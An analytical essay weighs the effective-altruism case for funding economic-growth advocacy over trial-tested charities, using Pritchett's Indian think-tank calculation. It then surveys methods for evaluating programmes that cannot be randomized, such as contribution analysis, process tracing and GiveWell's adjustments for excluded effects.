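A donor who pays only for trial-tested programmes cannot pay for work on national economic policy. Halstead and Hillebrandt (2020), in *Growth and the case against randomistas*, argue that such donors give up a great deal. They wrote for the effective altruism movement, which looks for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money. Many of its members follow GiveWell, which in 2018 directed $161 million to charities with trial evidence.

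The argument has three premises:

1. Economic growth explains much of the difference in welfare between countries.
2. Trial-tested programmes have almost no effect on growth.
3. Research and advocacy can influence growth policy often enough to be worth far more per dollar than the programmes.

Halstead and Hillebrandt conclude that donors should seriously consider promoting economic growth. They address donors who pay directly for tested programmes, and leave open whether growth advocacy is also better than vaccine research or campaigns to get governments to adopt a tested programme.

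### Growth and welfare

The evidence for the first premise is a set of strong correlations. In 2016 the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow combined consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality into one measure of welfare, which has a correlation of 0.96 with income per person. There are exceptions. France's income per person is about 60% of America's, but its welfare is 92% of the American level because the French have more leisure, longer lives and less inequality.

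Poverty closely follows income. Using 389 national surveys, Pritchett found that median consumption accounts for about 98% of the variation in poverty rates, leaving less than 2% for everything else, including anti-poverty programmes.

| Change | Share of people on less than $1.90 a day |
|---|---|
| None | 72.2% |
| Poverty one standard deviation lower than consumption predicts | 68.6% |
| Growth 0.2 points a year faster for 20 years | 67.8% |
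| Growth 2 points a year faster for 20 years | 35.9% |

A factor can explain little of the variation between countries and still be an excellent thing to fund. For example, a cheap vaccine that every country already uses explains none of the variation. Countries and donors have spent little on anti-poverty programmes relative to national incomes, so one would expect the programmes to explain only a small share of the variation even if they worked well.

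The correlations also leave some doubt about cause. A commenter on Hauke Hillebrandt's forum post of the essay cited the economist Richard Easterlin, who found no rise in life satisfaction in China over two decades while income per person quadrupled. Another commenter noted that a review Halstead and Hillebrandt rely on finds little evidence that growth improves health in the short run. Many cheap health technologies are already available to poor countries, and whether they use them depends more on political will than on income. Halstead and Hillebrandt themselves report that sixty years of progress in public health added about eight years to life expectancy at a given income.

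### What tested programmes add to national income

For the second premise, they compare growth with the graduation approach, a package of livestock, cash and training that researchers tested in six countries. In *The Debate about RCTs in Development is Over* (2019), Pritchett supposes that Ethiopia spends $1 billion on this package, or $1,000 on each of a million people. If each of them gains $1,700, the total gain is $1.7 billion, which averages $17 per Ethiopian. Pritchett and his co-authors value the growth acceleration that began in Vietnam in 1989 at about $6,900 per person.

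The $1,700 figure may be too high. Pritchett calculates that if the third year's gains faded as fast as spending on durable goods did between the second and third years, the programme would cost more than it yielded in four of the six countries. The comparison also covers only the size of the gains, and nobody knows what it would cost a donor to bring about growth like Vietnam's.

An academic economist among the commenters objected that health charities do not exist to raise growth. Bed nets and eye surgery benefit people directly, the economist argued, so their small effect on national income is not a flaw. Halstead replied that GiveWell rated deworming, whose main benefit is higher earnings, about as highly as its other top charities, so if growth advocacy beats deworming, it should beat the others too. This reply holds only if GiveWell correctly weighs income against lives saved and growth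 advocacy does beat deworming.

In *Poor Economics*, Banerjee and Duflo compare a tested programme favourably with economic growth. Kenyan children who received deworming treatment for two years instead of one earned 20% more as adults. Incomes would take four years to rise as much at 4.5% a year, Kenya's best sustained growth rate in recent memory, and they add that nobody has a policy that could produce such growth. They concede that the gain might shrink if every child were treated, since some of the treated children may have taken jobs that others would have had.

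### Pritchett's calculation

The third premise depends on a calculation from a speech Pritchett gave to British aid economists, which the Center for Global Development published as *The Perils of Partial Attribution* (2017). In 1982 the Ford Foundation gave initial funding to the Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations, a think tank that studied India's options for opening its economy. After a crisis in 1991, India relied more on markets and foreign trade. Pritchett estimates that growth accelerated in 1993 and again in 2002, and that these accelerations were worth $1.1 trillion and $2.5 trillion compared with earlier trends.

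He multiplies the value of the growth by the chance that the grant was decisive for the think tank and by the chance that the think tank was decisive for policy. He guesses that Ford gave $36 million. Halstead and Hillebrandt use his optimistic inputs and add a case more favourable to tested programmes, in which the growth is worth only as much as Vietnam's.

| | Pritchett, optimistic | Pritchett, pessimistic | Case favouring tested programmes |
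|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the grant created the think tank | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the think tank brought about the growth | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Value of the growth | $3.6 trillion | $3.6 trillion | $455 billion |
| Expected gain | $180 billion | $3.6 billion | $455 million |
| Return per dollar | 5,000 | 100 | 13 |

They put the return on the graduation approach at 1.7, which makes the optimistic case about 2,900 times better. The last column compares growth with the Malaria Consortium, a charity they take to have a return of 5.4, about three times that of the graduation approach. Growth is still 2.4 times better in this comparison.

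Halstead and Hillebrandt also compare the returns of whole institutions with those of the graduation approach. They assume that 40,000 economists cost $6 billion a year for 50 years, or $300 billion in all. At a return of 1.6, the graduation approach would have turned that money into $480 billion of benefits. China's growth acceleration was worth about $14 trillion, so the economists did better if they raised the chance of China's reforms by more than about 3.4 percentage points. A similar calculation for the International Monetary Fund contains an error. To match the graduation approach, the fund's $60 billion of spending over 50 years would have had to produce a 9.6% chance of averting a $1 trillion crisis, not the 7% they give. These figures are averages for past spending, and Halstead and Hillebrandt accept that the next dollar may achieve less.

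Pritchett argues that donors neglect this kind of work because they want to claim credit. If Ford had spent the money on girls' schooling, it could have named the girls and tested the effect with a trial. On his generous assumption of a 20% return, the girls would have gained an extra $7.2 million.

### Whether economists know how to raise growth

Banerjee and Duflo doubt that advisers can offer anything reliable. In their article *How Poverty Ends*, they list policies that governments should avoid, such as hyperinflation and state ownership of everything from shipyards to shoe factories, but say that hardly any government still wants them. They recall a World Bank commission on growth that consulted 300 academic experts and found no general principles. In *Good Economics for Hard Times*, they ask how anyone could know whether India would have kept growing without the 1991 reforms, as it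 had been opening to trade since the 1980s. They also write that the improvement in Indian manufacturing after 2002 seems unrelated to any policy. If so, a think tank could not have caused most of the $3.6 trillion.

Pritchett answers that China, India, Vietnam and Indonesia changed their economic policies partly because of economists' evidence and then grew much faster. He says that anyone who denies the connection must attribute each case to luck. He also says that economists predict economic collapses better than growth accelerations, and that they warned Venezuela's government about the policies that led to its depression. He admits two large failures, the lost decades in Latin America and the slump in some former Soviet countries after they adopted recommended reforms.

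He also thinks advice could fail often and still be worth giving. If ten countries received it and only one grew faster, by 2 points a year for 20 years, the average gain would be 0.2 points a year. By the figures above for the poorest countries, that would reduce poverty about as much as a very successful set of anti-poverty programmes. But this assumes the advice does no harm in the other nine.

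Several commenters thought the obstacle was politics. One argued that terrible growth policies are at a historic low and that the remaining barriers are poor implementation and officials' indifference or hostility. Hillebrandt replied that a fifth of all countries, and a quarter of those in sub-Saharan Africa, still have bad policies. The economist who had defended health charities saw little reason to believe that paying for more economists would change this, since the world already has many.

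### Credit, selection and harm

Pritchett says that hundreds or thousands of people contributed to India's change of policy. If a hundred of them each claimed to have raised the chance of the reforms by 10 points, they could all be right only if each person's help depended on the others'. A 10% chance is plausible for one think tank only if its rivals and allies get much less, and no historical record shows what its share was. Development funds sometimes assign credit by another rule. The Global Innovation Fund's *GIF Social Rate of Return* divides a project's benefits in proportion to what each funder paid toward its development. The shares then can't add up to more than the whole, but a funder gets credit even if others would have paid.

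A larger problem is that Pritchett chose a think tank in India, which went on to have one of the largest growth accelerations on record. A foundation choosing in 1982 could not have known which country's growth would accelerate, and might have supported economists in Malawi or Kenya, which Pritchett lists among the countries that lost most from growth slowdowns.

The calculation also assumes that advocacy can only help. Halstead and Hillebrandt acknowledge that economists contributed to some of the slowdowns since 1945, and that the 20 largest slowdowns cost $35 trillion, more than the $30 trillion gained in the 20 largest accelerations. They reasonably reply that a critic cannot claim both that advisers have no influence and that they do great damage. They rightly add that research could prevent bad advice. Even so, an evaluator has to subtract the expected damage from the expected benefits.

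They also list political risk as a drawback of campaigning for growth policy. Handing out bed nets offends few people, but a Western funder that campaigns to open another country's economy to trade is taking sides in that country's politics, which is more awkward.

### Where the conclusion flips

Let *q* be the chance that a $36 million grant brings about growth worth $3.6 trillion. The expected return is *q* × 3.6 trillion / 36 million, or 100,000 × *q*. That exceeds the Malaria Consortium's 5.4 if *q* is more than 0.0054%, or about one in 18,500. Pritchett's pessimistic inputs imply a chance of one in 1,000, so if only this probability changed, it would have to be more than 18 times lower for the Malaria Consortium to have the higher return.

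The ranking reverses more easily after accounting for selection and for who receives the gains. Suppose that only one in 20 of the countries a foundation might choose offers an opening like India's. Suppose also that growth benefits people who are on average five times as rich as those in the programmes, and that an extra dollar is worth a fifth as much to them. Both inputs are illustrative.

| Adjustment | Return, optimistic chances | Return, pessimistic chances |
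|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 100 |
| One country in 20 offers an opening | 250 | 5 |
| The gains also count for a fifth as much | 50 | 1 |

Growth advocacy still outperforms the Malaria Consortium by a factor of nine under the optimistic probabilities, but it falls behind after the first adjustment under the pessimistic ones. Pritchett also ignores the delay between the grant and the growth. At a discount rate of 5%, accounting for this delay would cut each return by a little more than half if his values apply to the year each acceleration began.

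The risk of harm can reverse the result. If a grant raises the chances of a good policy change and an equally large bad one by 0.1 percentage points each, its expected value is zero. If a donor knows only that the net effect on the chance of growth is between −0.05 and 0.1 percentage points, the return is between −50 and 100. She is then clueless about whether advocacy is better than malaria prevention, and under bracketing she would set aside advocacy's effect on growth. Halstead and Hillebrandt would say that the record since 1950 rules out the negative part of her range. If they are right, the effect is assessable and she has to count it.

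Their case for researching growth policy is stronger than their case for growth policy itself. They propose about four person-years of research, which would cost $600,000 at the salary they assume for economists. If success would let donors move $15 million, a tenth of one year's giving, to something twice as good, the research would be worth its cost with a 4% chance of success. They knew of no published work on the question by anyone in the movement. A donor who meant to do the most good but had never looked into growth fell short of her own standard, even if growth policy would have proved the worse choice.

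### The return on small tested ideas

Halstead and Hillebrandt use the graduation approach and malaria prevention as benchmarks, which may understate what trials can lead to. Kremer helped USAID found Development Innovation Ventures (DIV) in 2010. According to the Center for Global Development, DIV gave small grants for pilots, larger ones for rigorous tests (typically randomized trials), and the largest for expanding what worked.

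Duflo and Kremer (2023) report that nine of the 41 innovations that DIV funded in its first two years reached more than a million people. Researchers could put a dollar value on the benefits of five. By 2019 those five had produced $281 million in social benefits, 17 times the cost of the whole portfolio (about $16.5 million, including administration). If the five had contributed equally, the benefits from each would have been more than three times that cost. According to the Center for Global Development, Kremer and his co-authors therefore argue that funders should judge the portfolio as a whole and not each grant.

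The abstract on NYU Abu Dhabi's *Is Development Economics a Good Investment* page describes $17 per dollar as a minimum, since the calculation gives no value to the other 36 innovations. That figure would be too high if some of those innovations did harm. The estimate has also risen from five to one, which USAID's *DIV 10 Year Look Back Report* took from a 2019 version of the study, to 17 to one, which USAID (2022) took from a 2021 version. Both figures describe the early portfolio, which received about a tenth of the $172 million that DIV had invested by the later report. Kremer is not a neutral judge either, since he was DIV's scientific director and helped to develop some of the innovations, as he discloses in slides on the study by Kremer, Gallant and colleagues (2022).

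DIV's return of 17 is higher than the 13 in Halstead and Hillebrandt's least favourable case for growth, so growth policy no longer comes out ahead in that case if the alternative is a fund like DIV. The return is still far below Pritchett's optimistic figure. The innovations that spread most tended to have low unit costs, an existing business or government to distribute them, and rigorous tests behind them. A change in trade policy would not fit that description, so DIV's record weakens the claim that tested ideas are small but does not show that untestable ones are worse.

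### What funders have done

Pritchett gives one example of trials drawing money away from growth research. The British government first funded the International Growth Centre to improve advice on growth, and the centre later paid for a trial of microcredit in Morocco.

GiveWell had announced in 2019 that it would look beyond programmes with trials. Replying to Hillebrandt's post, a staff member said that trials let GiveWell make a public case that donors can check. GiveWell was starting with health policy, such as the regulation of alcohol, pesticides and lead paint, where it had experience. It planned to look at growth later, but expected this to be hard to analyse because so many things affect growth, from roads to monetary policy to peace.

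Another commenter suggested that donors who insist on evidence choose tested programmes over growth policy, while those who accept speculative arguments tend to prefer reducing the risk of global catastrophe.

The best use of money also depends on how much a funder has to give. Hillebrandt quoted Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, who said that a leveraged grant might be ten times better for an individual donor. But Berger added that his organization would eventually have to give away a billion dollars a year or more. Growth advocacy could therefore be the best use of the first few million and still receive a small share of the total. Open Philanthropy has since set up a programme for economic growth in low- and middle-income countries and renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

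DIV has also paid for tests of small ideas. It closed when the Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025, and reopened in February 2026 as an independent nonprofit, the DIV Fund, with $48 million from two private donors (Fortune, 2026). Coefficient Giving provided $45 million of this (DIV Fund, *One of America's best foreign aid programs is back from the dead*, 2026). The first $20 million went to projects that had lost their grants, and DIV Fund's *New $48M Fund Launches to Advance Cost-Effective Global Development Solutions* says the rest will last four years.

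## Evaluating programmes that cannot be randomized

Pritchett had to guess the chance that an Indian think tank brought about the country's economic reforms, because India reformed only once and had no comparison group. Evaluators have other methods for such cases, most of them forms of theory-based evaluation. The evaluator writes down a theory of change, the chain of steps by which a programme is supposed to produce its result, and looks for evidence on each step. If these methods work, donors could assess many effects they now leave out.

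Suppose a charity campaigns for a national ban on lead paint, which harms children who swallow its flakes or dust. The charity tests paint from shops, publishes the results and lobbies the health minister. Parliament passes a law four years later, and the charity's funder wants to know whether her money made a difference.

### Why a trial cannot answer her question

Nobody can randomize a charity's campaign for a national law on lead, because the country has only one parliament to persuade. Doctors, journalists and civil servants also wanted the law, and all of them may have helped. The children who benefit most may not be born for years. The charity also changed its goal during the campaign, from an outright ban to a strict limit on lead content.

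The UK government's evaluation guide, the *Magenta Book*, lists similar obstacles. Trials are less feasible when a programme adapts over time, starts everywhere at once, has effects that build up slowly, or is only distantly connected to its outcome. Some programmes can be evaluated without a comparison group. If engineers bring piped water to a village and people then spend less time fetching water, the cause is clear without a trial. This reasoning works only when the outcome would not have changed otherwise. When a charity tries to influence a minister, for example, the minister might have acted anyway.

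Researchers could test parts of the campaign. For example, they could choose by lottery which members of parliament the charity briefs, and compare what members then say about lead. Evaluators may be tempted to break up a broad programme in this way because they can make stronger causal claims about narrow programmes. But they may then miss how the parts work together, as Elliot Stern and colleagues warn in *Broadening the Range of Designs and Methods for Impact Evaluations* (2012), a study for Britain's aid ministry, DFID. A trial of briefings would not show whether the shop tests made the briefings persuasive, or whether either got the law passed.

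Economists could also compare children's blood lead levels with those in similar countries that have no ban. That would help them estimate the effect of the law, but not the effect of the campaign on the law.

The ministry commissioned the study because the methods it had been paying for, which were mainly experimental and statistical, suited only a small proportion of its programmes.

### Contribution analysis, step by step

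John Mayne, who had worked in Canada's national audit office, developed contribution analysis for programmes like this. He sets out its six steps in *Contribution Analysis*, a 2008 brief from ILAC, a programme on learning in agricultural research.

The evaluator first decides which question to answer. Mayne thinks that "To what extent did the programme cause the outcome?" is often unanswerable or even meaningless when many things influence a result. He prefers to ask whether it is reasonable to conclude that the programme made a difference. The evaluator also decides how sure the funder needs to be, lists the other likely influences, and checks whether a programme of this size could plausibly have made a difference. For example, a charity with three staff might influence a minister's decision on a paint standard, but probably not on the national budget.

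She then writes the theory of change:

1. The charity tests paint from shops and finds lead in most of it.
2. Newspapers report the results and parents complain.
3. The health minister brings a bill to parliament.
4. Parliament passes the bill.
5. Manufacturers stop adding lead, and children absorb less of it.

Each link has an assumption and a risk. The link between the newspapers and the minister depends on him caring about bad press, and it could fail if manufacturers persuade him to wait. The charity controls the shop tests and can influence journalists and the minister through direct contact, but it has only indirect influence on what follows. If the people involved disagree about how the campaign worked, the evaluator may have to examine several theories.

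Next she gathers the existing evidence. The charity's files show that it carried out the tests. Newspapers printed the results, and the parliamentary record gives the date of the vote. Research from other countries indicates how far such laws reduce exposure. She also learns that a neighbouring country banned lead paint a year earlier, which could explain the vote instead.

She can now draft the contribution story and look for its weak points. The link from the tests to the newspapers is strong, but the link from the newspapers to the minister is weak because she knows only that one came before the other.

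From that, she knows where to look for further evidence. She interviews officials and manufacturers and obtains early drafts of the bill. She learns that the ministry began drafting before the charity published any tests. The minister later shelved the bill because manufacturers told him that lead-free paint would cost too much. He revived it two months after the charity sent him evidence that three local firms already sold lead-free paint at the usual price.

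In the revised story, the charity probably helped to rescue the ban but did not put it on the agenda. If important links remain weak, the evaluator repeats the last few steps. Mayne expects the final story to be more credible than the first but not foolproof.

### What counts as a finding

Mayne lists four conditions for concluding that a programme contributed to a result: the theory of change is sound and some of the main participants accept it; the programme carried out its activities; the expected chain of results occurred; and other influences either made no significant contribution or receive their share of the credit.

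The finding is then a sentence, such as "the charity's price evidence helped to revive the bill, together with a sympathetic minister and firms that could switch cheaply", rather than a number like the 4-point gain in the trial of extra teachers described earlier. Stern and colleagues conclude that most development programmes are "contributory causes", which work only in combination with other factors. A percentage share of the credit can therefore be meaningless. If the minister needed both the price evidence and firms able to switch, removing either would have stopped the bill, so either could be given all of the credit.

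The conclusion depends mostly on the fourth condition. All five steps of the charity's theory could have occurred even if the minister was already about to revive the bill because the neighbour's ban threatened paint exports. An evaluator who confirms every step but neglects this rival explanation has shown that the law followed the campaign, but not that the campaign helped bring it about.

How much of the chain she has to check depends on what researchers already know. An evaluation of a vaccination programme may need only a record of the doses given, because earlier studies show that the vaccine produces immunity. For the paint campaign, she could establish for herself whether it influenced the minister, and rely on earlier research for how bans affect children.

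### Process tracing

Process tracing tests a causal explanation of a single case by weighing clues. Political scientists have used it for decades, and according to *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation* it has much in common with contribution analysis. For each clue, the evaluator asks how likely she would be to find it if her hypothesis were true, and how likely if it were false. Here the hypothesis is that the charity's price evidence led the minister to revive the bill.

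A hoop test looks for something that almost has to be there if the hypothesis is true. In this case, the minister's office must have received the evidence before he revived the bill. If the evidence arrived afterwards, the hypothesis is ruled out. If it arrived in time, the hypothesis gains only a little support, because the evidence may have gone unread.

A smoking gun test looks for something that would be very surprising if the hypothesis were false, such as a private memo in which the minister gives the price evidence as his reason. Finding the memo strongly supports the hypothesis, but not finding it is only weak evidence against it, because ministers often leave no such record. According to BetterEvaluation, a website for evaluators, the name comes from catching a murder suspect with a gun that has just been fired.

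A straw in the wind is a clue that slightly favours one explanation, such as the fact that the minister had once met the charity's director. A doubly decisive test would confirm one explanation and rule out the others. A full and candid record of the minister's decision might do this, but evaluators rarely have such evidence.

### Adding probabilities

Some evaluators use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to put numbers on these tests. Let *p* be the probability the evaluator gives the hypothesis before she looks for a clue, *a* the chance of finding the clue if the hypothesis is true, and *b* the chance if it is false. If she finds the clue, the new probability is

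*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose she starts with a probability of 0.3 that the price evidence mattered. The clue is whether two officials, interviewed separately, both name that evidence as the minister's reason. She thinks the chance that both do is 0.6 if the evidence mattered and 0.1 if it didn't. If both name it, the probability rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.07) = 0.72. Otherwise, it falls to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.63) = 0.16.

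The same formula shows how the four tests differ. The chances in the table are illustrative, and the starting probability is again 0.3.

| Test | Chance of the clue if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false | Probability after finding the clue | Probability after not finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Smoking gun | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
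| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.02 |

A failed search counts against the hypothesis only if the search could have succeeded. If officials refuse all interviews as a matter of policy, their silence is equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true, and the probability stays at 0.3. Clues also have to be independent. If a newspaper later quotes the same two officials, the evaluator has learned nothing new, but treating the article as a second clue of equal strength would raise the probability from 0.72 to 0.94.

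The result also depends on numbers the evaluator has to judge for herself. If officials often credit campaigners out of politeness, the chance of hearing such praise when the evidence didn't matter might be 0.3 instead of 0.1, and the probability would rise only to 0.46. With the original chances, a starting probability of 0.1 would rise to 0.40, and one of 0.5 would rise to 0.86.

Even an accurate 0.72 is only the probability that the campaign made a difference, and does not measure how large the difference was. In *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (2014), Befani and Mayne say that their procedure, which combines the two methods, aims at "increasing our confidence" that a programme had an impact, not at measuring the impact.

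Evaluators have used these methods on real policy changes. In *Clearing the fog*, Befani, D'Errico and colleagues (2016) report that research in Uganda let them state their confidence in such claims transparently and replicably. BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* describes a version called contribution tracing, which evaluators applied to a campaign for universal health care in Ghana.

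### Realist evaluation

A funder may also want to know whether the same campaign would work in another country. Realist evaluators try to answer this by asking what works, for whom and in what circumstances. They look for the reasoning that led people to respond to a programme and the conditions that made them reason that way. The minister may have acted because the price evidence removed his fear of a fight with manufacturers. In a country with no local maker of lead-free paint, the same leaflet would not work.

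Deaton and Cartwright give similar advice about extending the results of trials. The UK government says realist evaluation takes a lot of time and expertise, is hard to explain, and does not often give a numerical effect.

### How evaluators can favour the programme

An evaluator usually starts from the campaign's own account of how it succeeded, interviews people who worked on it, and already knows that the law passed. This makes it easy to find support for the expected story and stop looking. The charity or its funder often pays her, and might not hire her again if she concludes that the campaign made no difference.

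Agreeing on the evidence in advance leaves less room for this. In contribution tracing, the evaluator meets everyone concerned before collecting data, and together they decide what would prove or disprove the claim. Outside "critical friends" then challenge the results. BetterEvaluation credits the method with reducing confirmation bias, the habit of noticing evidence that fits what one already believes. But the meeting will help less if everyone there wants the same answer, so the manufacturers who opposed the ban would be more useful participants than the charity's allies.

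Contribution analysis leaves more room for the bias, because the evaluator revises her theory as she goes. The World Bank presents this as a strength. Its evaluators move back and forth between evidence, theory and rival explanations until they have an account that fits, rather than treating the first theory of change as a hypothesis to test. An account built this way will fit the evidence whether or not it is true, so it needs checking against evidence that was not used to build it. The Bank's evaluators also recommend working out how the change happened before asking what the programme did, which makes it harder to start by assuming that the programme mattered.

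### Why advocacy is especially hard

In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011), Mark Schmitt and Steven Teles doubt that formal methods suit political campaigns at all. They compare two American campaigns. Supporters of health care reform spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research, media work, coalitions and grassroots organizing, and won in 2010 after decades of effort and a prominent failure in the early 1990s. Supporters of a cap on carbon emissions with tradable permits used a similar strategy for more than a decade. They had the backing of large businesses and a former vice president with an Oscar-winning film, but their bill never reached the Senate floor.

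Teles and Schmitt say that the health campaign may have succeeded where the other failed mainly because of luck. This is a serious problem for contribution analysis. An evaluator who studied only the health campaign could confirm nearly every step in its theory of change and conclude that the strategy worked, even though most of the same steps were in place in the campaign that failed.

Political opponents also adapt. Flooding Congress with phone calls was once an effective way to show mass support, but it became nearly useless once everyone did it. Meeting interim goals can be misleading, because a victory in one state may rouse the opposition and a modest law may persuade politicians that they have dealt with the problem. And since no law is the work of a single group, many groups will claim to have been decisive.

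In *A shield not a sword*, an interview with the consultancy Firetail, Teles compares advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers. The advocate has to have a bullet ready, but whether it fires on a given day is mostly chance. Schmitt adds that much evaluation is self-justification.

They want funders to rely on trained judgement instead. They recommend funding many different efforts, judging the whole portfolio over as long a period as possible, and assessing organizations by their ability to adapt rather than by single campaigns. They liken a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst who learns which sources to trust. Natsios's agency had people with this kind of knowledge, but legislators had no way to check it. A portfolio averages out luck, but it does not show who deserves credit for a joint success, which was also a difficulty with Pritchett's think tank.

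Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy*, a reply to the article, offers a more structured approach, in which funders check a proposed campaign against nine conditions, such as effective champions and favourable timing, and use the answers alongside expert judgement to compare proposals. Unlike contribution analysis, this helps funders choose between campaigns before they start. However, the conditions concern the chance of success, and a campaign that is likely to succeed may be for a law that achieves little.

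### Reliability and official advice

Two kinds of study would show how far to trust these methods. Researchers could give the same files to several teams of evaluators and see whether they reach the same conclusion. They could also have evaluators apply process tracing to programmes already tested in randomized trials, without telling them the results, and count how often the evaluators were right. Published comparisons of either kind are hard to find. The Uganda researchers call their method replicable, but people who can follow their reasoning might still choose different probabilities.

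Stern and colleagues called their report a proof of concept and said that many of the newer designs still needed field-testing. Their team included Mayne and Barbara Befani, who both did much to develop these methods, so the report is not an independent endorsement. An internal assessment at the World Bank found that its evaluators underused contribution analysis or used it inconsistently. In March 2026 the Bank published its *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice*, partly because evaluators had come to disagree about what the method involves and what claims it supports.

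The British government revised its evaluation guide, the *Magenta Book*, in May 2026, for the first time since 2020. According to the government's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026), theory-based methods were not among the six areas with substantive changes. The *Magenta Book* recommends these methods for complex programmes, long-term effects and cases with no suitable comparison group. A note to its table of eight theory-based methods says that all of them allow evaluators to attribute causes but none gives a precise effect size. The guide describes contribution tracing as "not for comparing interventions". *Tools and Tips* (2021), by the consultancy Itad, likewise considers contribution analysis unsuitable for questions about return on investment.

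One method on the government's list, qualitative comparative analysis, does involve comparison. The evaluator takes a set of cases, ideally between 10 and 50, and looks for combinations of features associated with success. A funder with records of thirty campaigns against lead paint could learn that those with both a willing minister and a local maker of lead-free paint usually succeeded. She would need consistent data on all thirty, including the failures.

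### From a contribution to a ranking

Process tracing can make a campaign's effect partly assessable. It can show the direction of the effect when a decision has a date, a written record and insiders willing to talk. It would help much less with a think tank whose influence spread over decades through hundreds of people, and not at all with the effect of bed nets on future population.

The size of the effect has to be estimated from other evidence. Suppose the paint law prevents harm worth $10 million a year and the campaign cost $2 million. If the charity did rescue the bill, it may have brought the law forward by one to ten years. With a 0.72 probability that the charity rescued the bill, the expected benefit is between $7.2 million and $72 million, or $3.60 to $36 per dollar spent. Halstead and Hillebrandt's estimate of the Malaria Consortium's return, 5.4, falls within that range, so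 the funder still can't rank the two. Officials might narrow the range by checking how long similar bills stay shelved.

She also has to decide about the next campaign, and she can learn little from evaluating a victory about how often campaigns win. If one in ten succeeds at this cost and the rest achieve nothing, the return falls to between 0.36 and 3.6, and malaria prevention is better across that whole range. Even if every success brought the law forward by ten years, campaigns would have to win more than 15% of the time to do better than malaria prevention. Teles and Schmitt believe that most advocacy efforts fail to reach even their modest goals, though they add that a failure can have benefits. The push for an Equal Rights Amendment to the American constitution failed, but it led to court decisions that achieved much of what its supporters wanted. To estimate the success rate, funders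 would have to pay for evaluations of failed campaigns too.

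## Ways to correct an evaluation or a budget for omitted effects

A funder can't wait for evaluations of every failed campaign before she decides where to give. If she suspects that her figures understate the value of some kinds of work, she can estimate what they leave out and add it. Or she can leave the figures unchanged and reserve part of her budget for work that scores badly on them.

### How GiveWell sizes its adjustments

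GiveWell builds a main model for each of its top charities, then adjusts the result for effects the model leaves out. In notes on its 2020 figures, GiveWell describes these "adjustments for excluded effects" as its best guesses.

Under an earlier version of the scoring scheme, staff guessed how much an omitted effect would change a charity's cost-effectiveness if they modelled it in full. They then scored the guess on how well evidence supported it, how easily they could have modelled the effect, and whether they counted the same effect for other charities. An effect that a randomized trial had shown in a similar setting got the top mark for evidence, and one that nobody could objectively justify got zero. The scores determined how much of the guess they counted.

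Adjusting the total by judgement for omitted effects, with smaller adjustments where evidence is weaker, restores some of what the main model leaves out. But it applies the model's preference for well-supported effects a second time, so a large effect with thin evidence may change the total less than a modest effect with good evidence. This method shrinks the estimates of omitted effects toward zero, which makes sense if those effects average about zero.

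Joshi, in an entry to GiveWell's contest for critics, objects that zero is often the wrong starting point, especially for harms. Suppose staff suspect a benefit worth 10 and a harm worth 10, and count only 30% of each because the evidence is weak. Discounting the benefit makes the charity look worse, which is the caution GiveWell intends, but discounting the harm makes it look better.

### A malaria programme in numbers

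GiveWell also includes some uncertain effects in its main model, at a discount. One example is the effect of seasonal malaria chemoprevention on later earnings. This program gives young children preventive medicine during the months when malaria spreads most. Its main benefit is fewer child deaths, but children who avoid malaria may also earn more as adults.

The evidence on income comes from two studies of historical campaigns to eradicate malaria. In one version of the calculation, GiveWell weighted the two studies 60% and 40% and concluded that each case averted before about age 15 raises yearly income by 2.15%. It cut this by 70%, to about 0.65%, then adjusted it further for differences between the historical settings and today's. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* attributes the 70% cut to uncertainty about the quality of the two studies. Even after the cut, higher incomes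 make up roughly 15% to 35% of the programme's modelled benefits.

GiveWell attributes 79% of the modelled benefit in the Nigerian state of Bauchi to fewer deaths among children under five, 2% to fewer deaths among older people, and 19% to higher incomes. If the total is 100, income contributes 19. Without the 70% cut, it would have contributed about 63 (19/0.3). The table shows how the total depends on the cut.

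| Cut applied to the income effect | Total benefit (GiveWell's figure = 100) |
|---|---|
| 100% (income left out) | 81 |
| 85% | about 91 |
| 70% (GiveWell's choice) | 100 |
| 50% | about 113 |
| None | about 144 |

Leaving income out would understate the programme by about a fifth on GiveWell's own view, so the correction is worth making. But the size of the cut is a judgement, and it can decide a ranking. If a rival programme scores 95 and has no effect on later income, chemoprevention ranks above it with a cut of 70% but below it with any cut above about 78%. An analyst who preferred the rival could choose 80%, and the evidence from two studies of past campaigns would not prove her wrong.

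A small change in the cut to an estimate matters more when the cut is very large. Happier Lives Institute's *A dozen doubts about GiveWell’s numbers* discusses deworming, where GiveWell cut the estimated effect on income by 87%, partly because the estimate relied on one long-term study. The institute argues that a second study now justifies a smaller cut, and offers 80% as an example, which it calls "a total guess". That change would raise the share of the effect that counts from 13% to 20%, so the same raw estimate would yield 54% more benefit.

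GiveWell has described some of its adjustments as "educated guesses", but it defends them. Its *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* says that sceptical adjustments to key inputs are its main protection against the optimizer's curse, though it sees room for improvement. GiveWell has also paid for outside checks, including research it commissioned in July 2023 on how childhood malaria affects later income, which Rethink Priorities' *Research in Brief* summarizes.

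An evaluator can make adjustments for omitted effects harder to skew by setting the rule before she sees the ranking and applying it to every programme. GiveWell scores whether it counts the same effect in its other evaluations, which serves this purpose. The rule may still be wrong, but she can't choose a different one for each programme she likes.

### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

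Statisticians can sometimes calculate late effects instead of guessing them. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early outcomes into one prediction of a later outcome. The method requires data from a trial that has measured only early outcomes so far, plus records on different people that include both the early outcomes and the late one. Those records need not show who received the programme.

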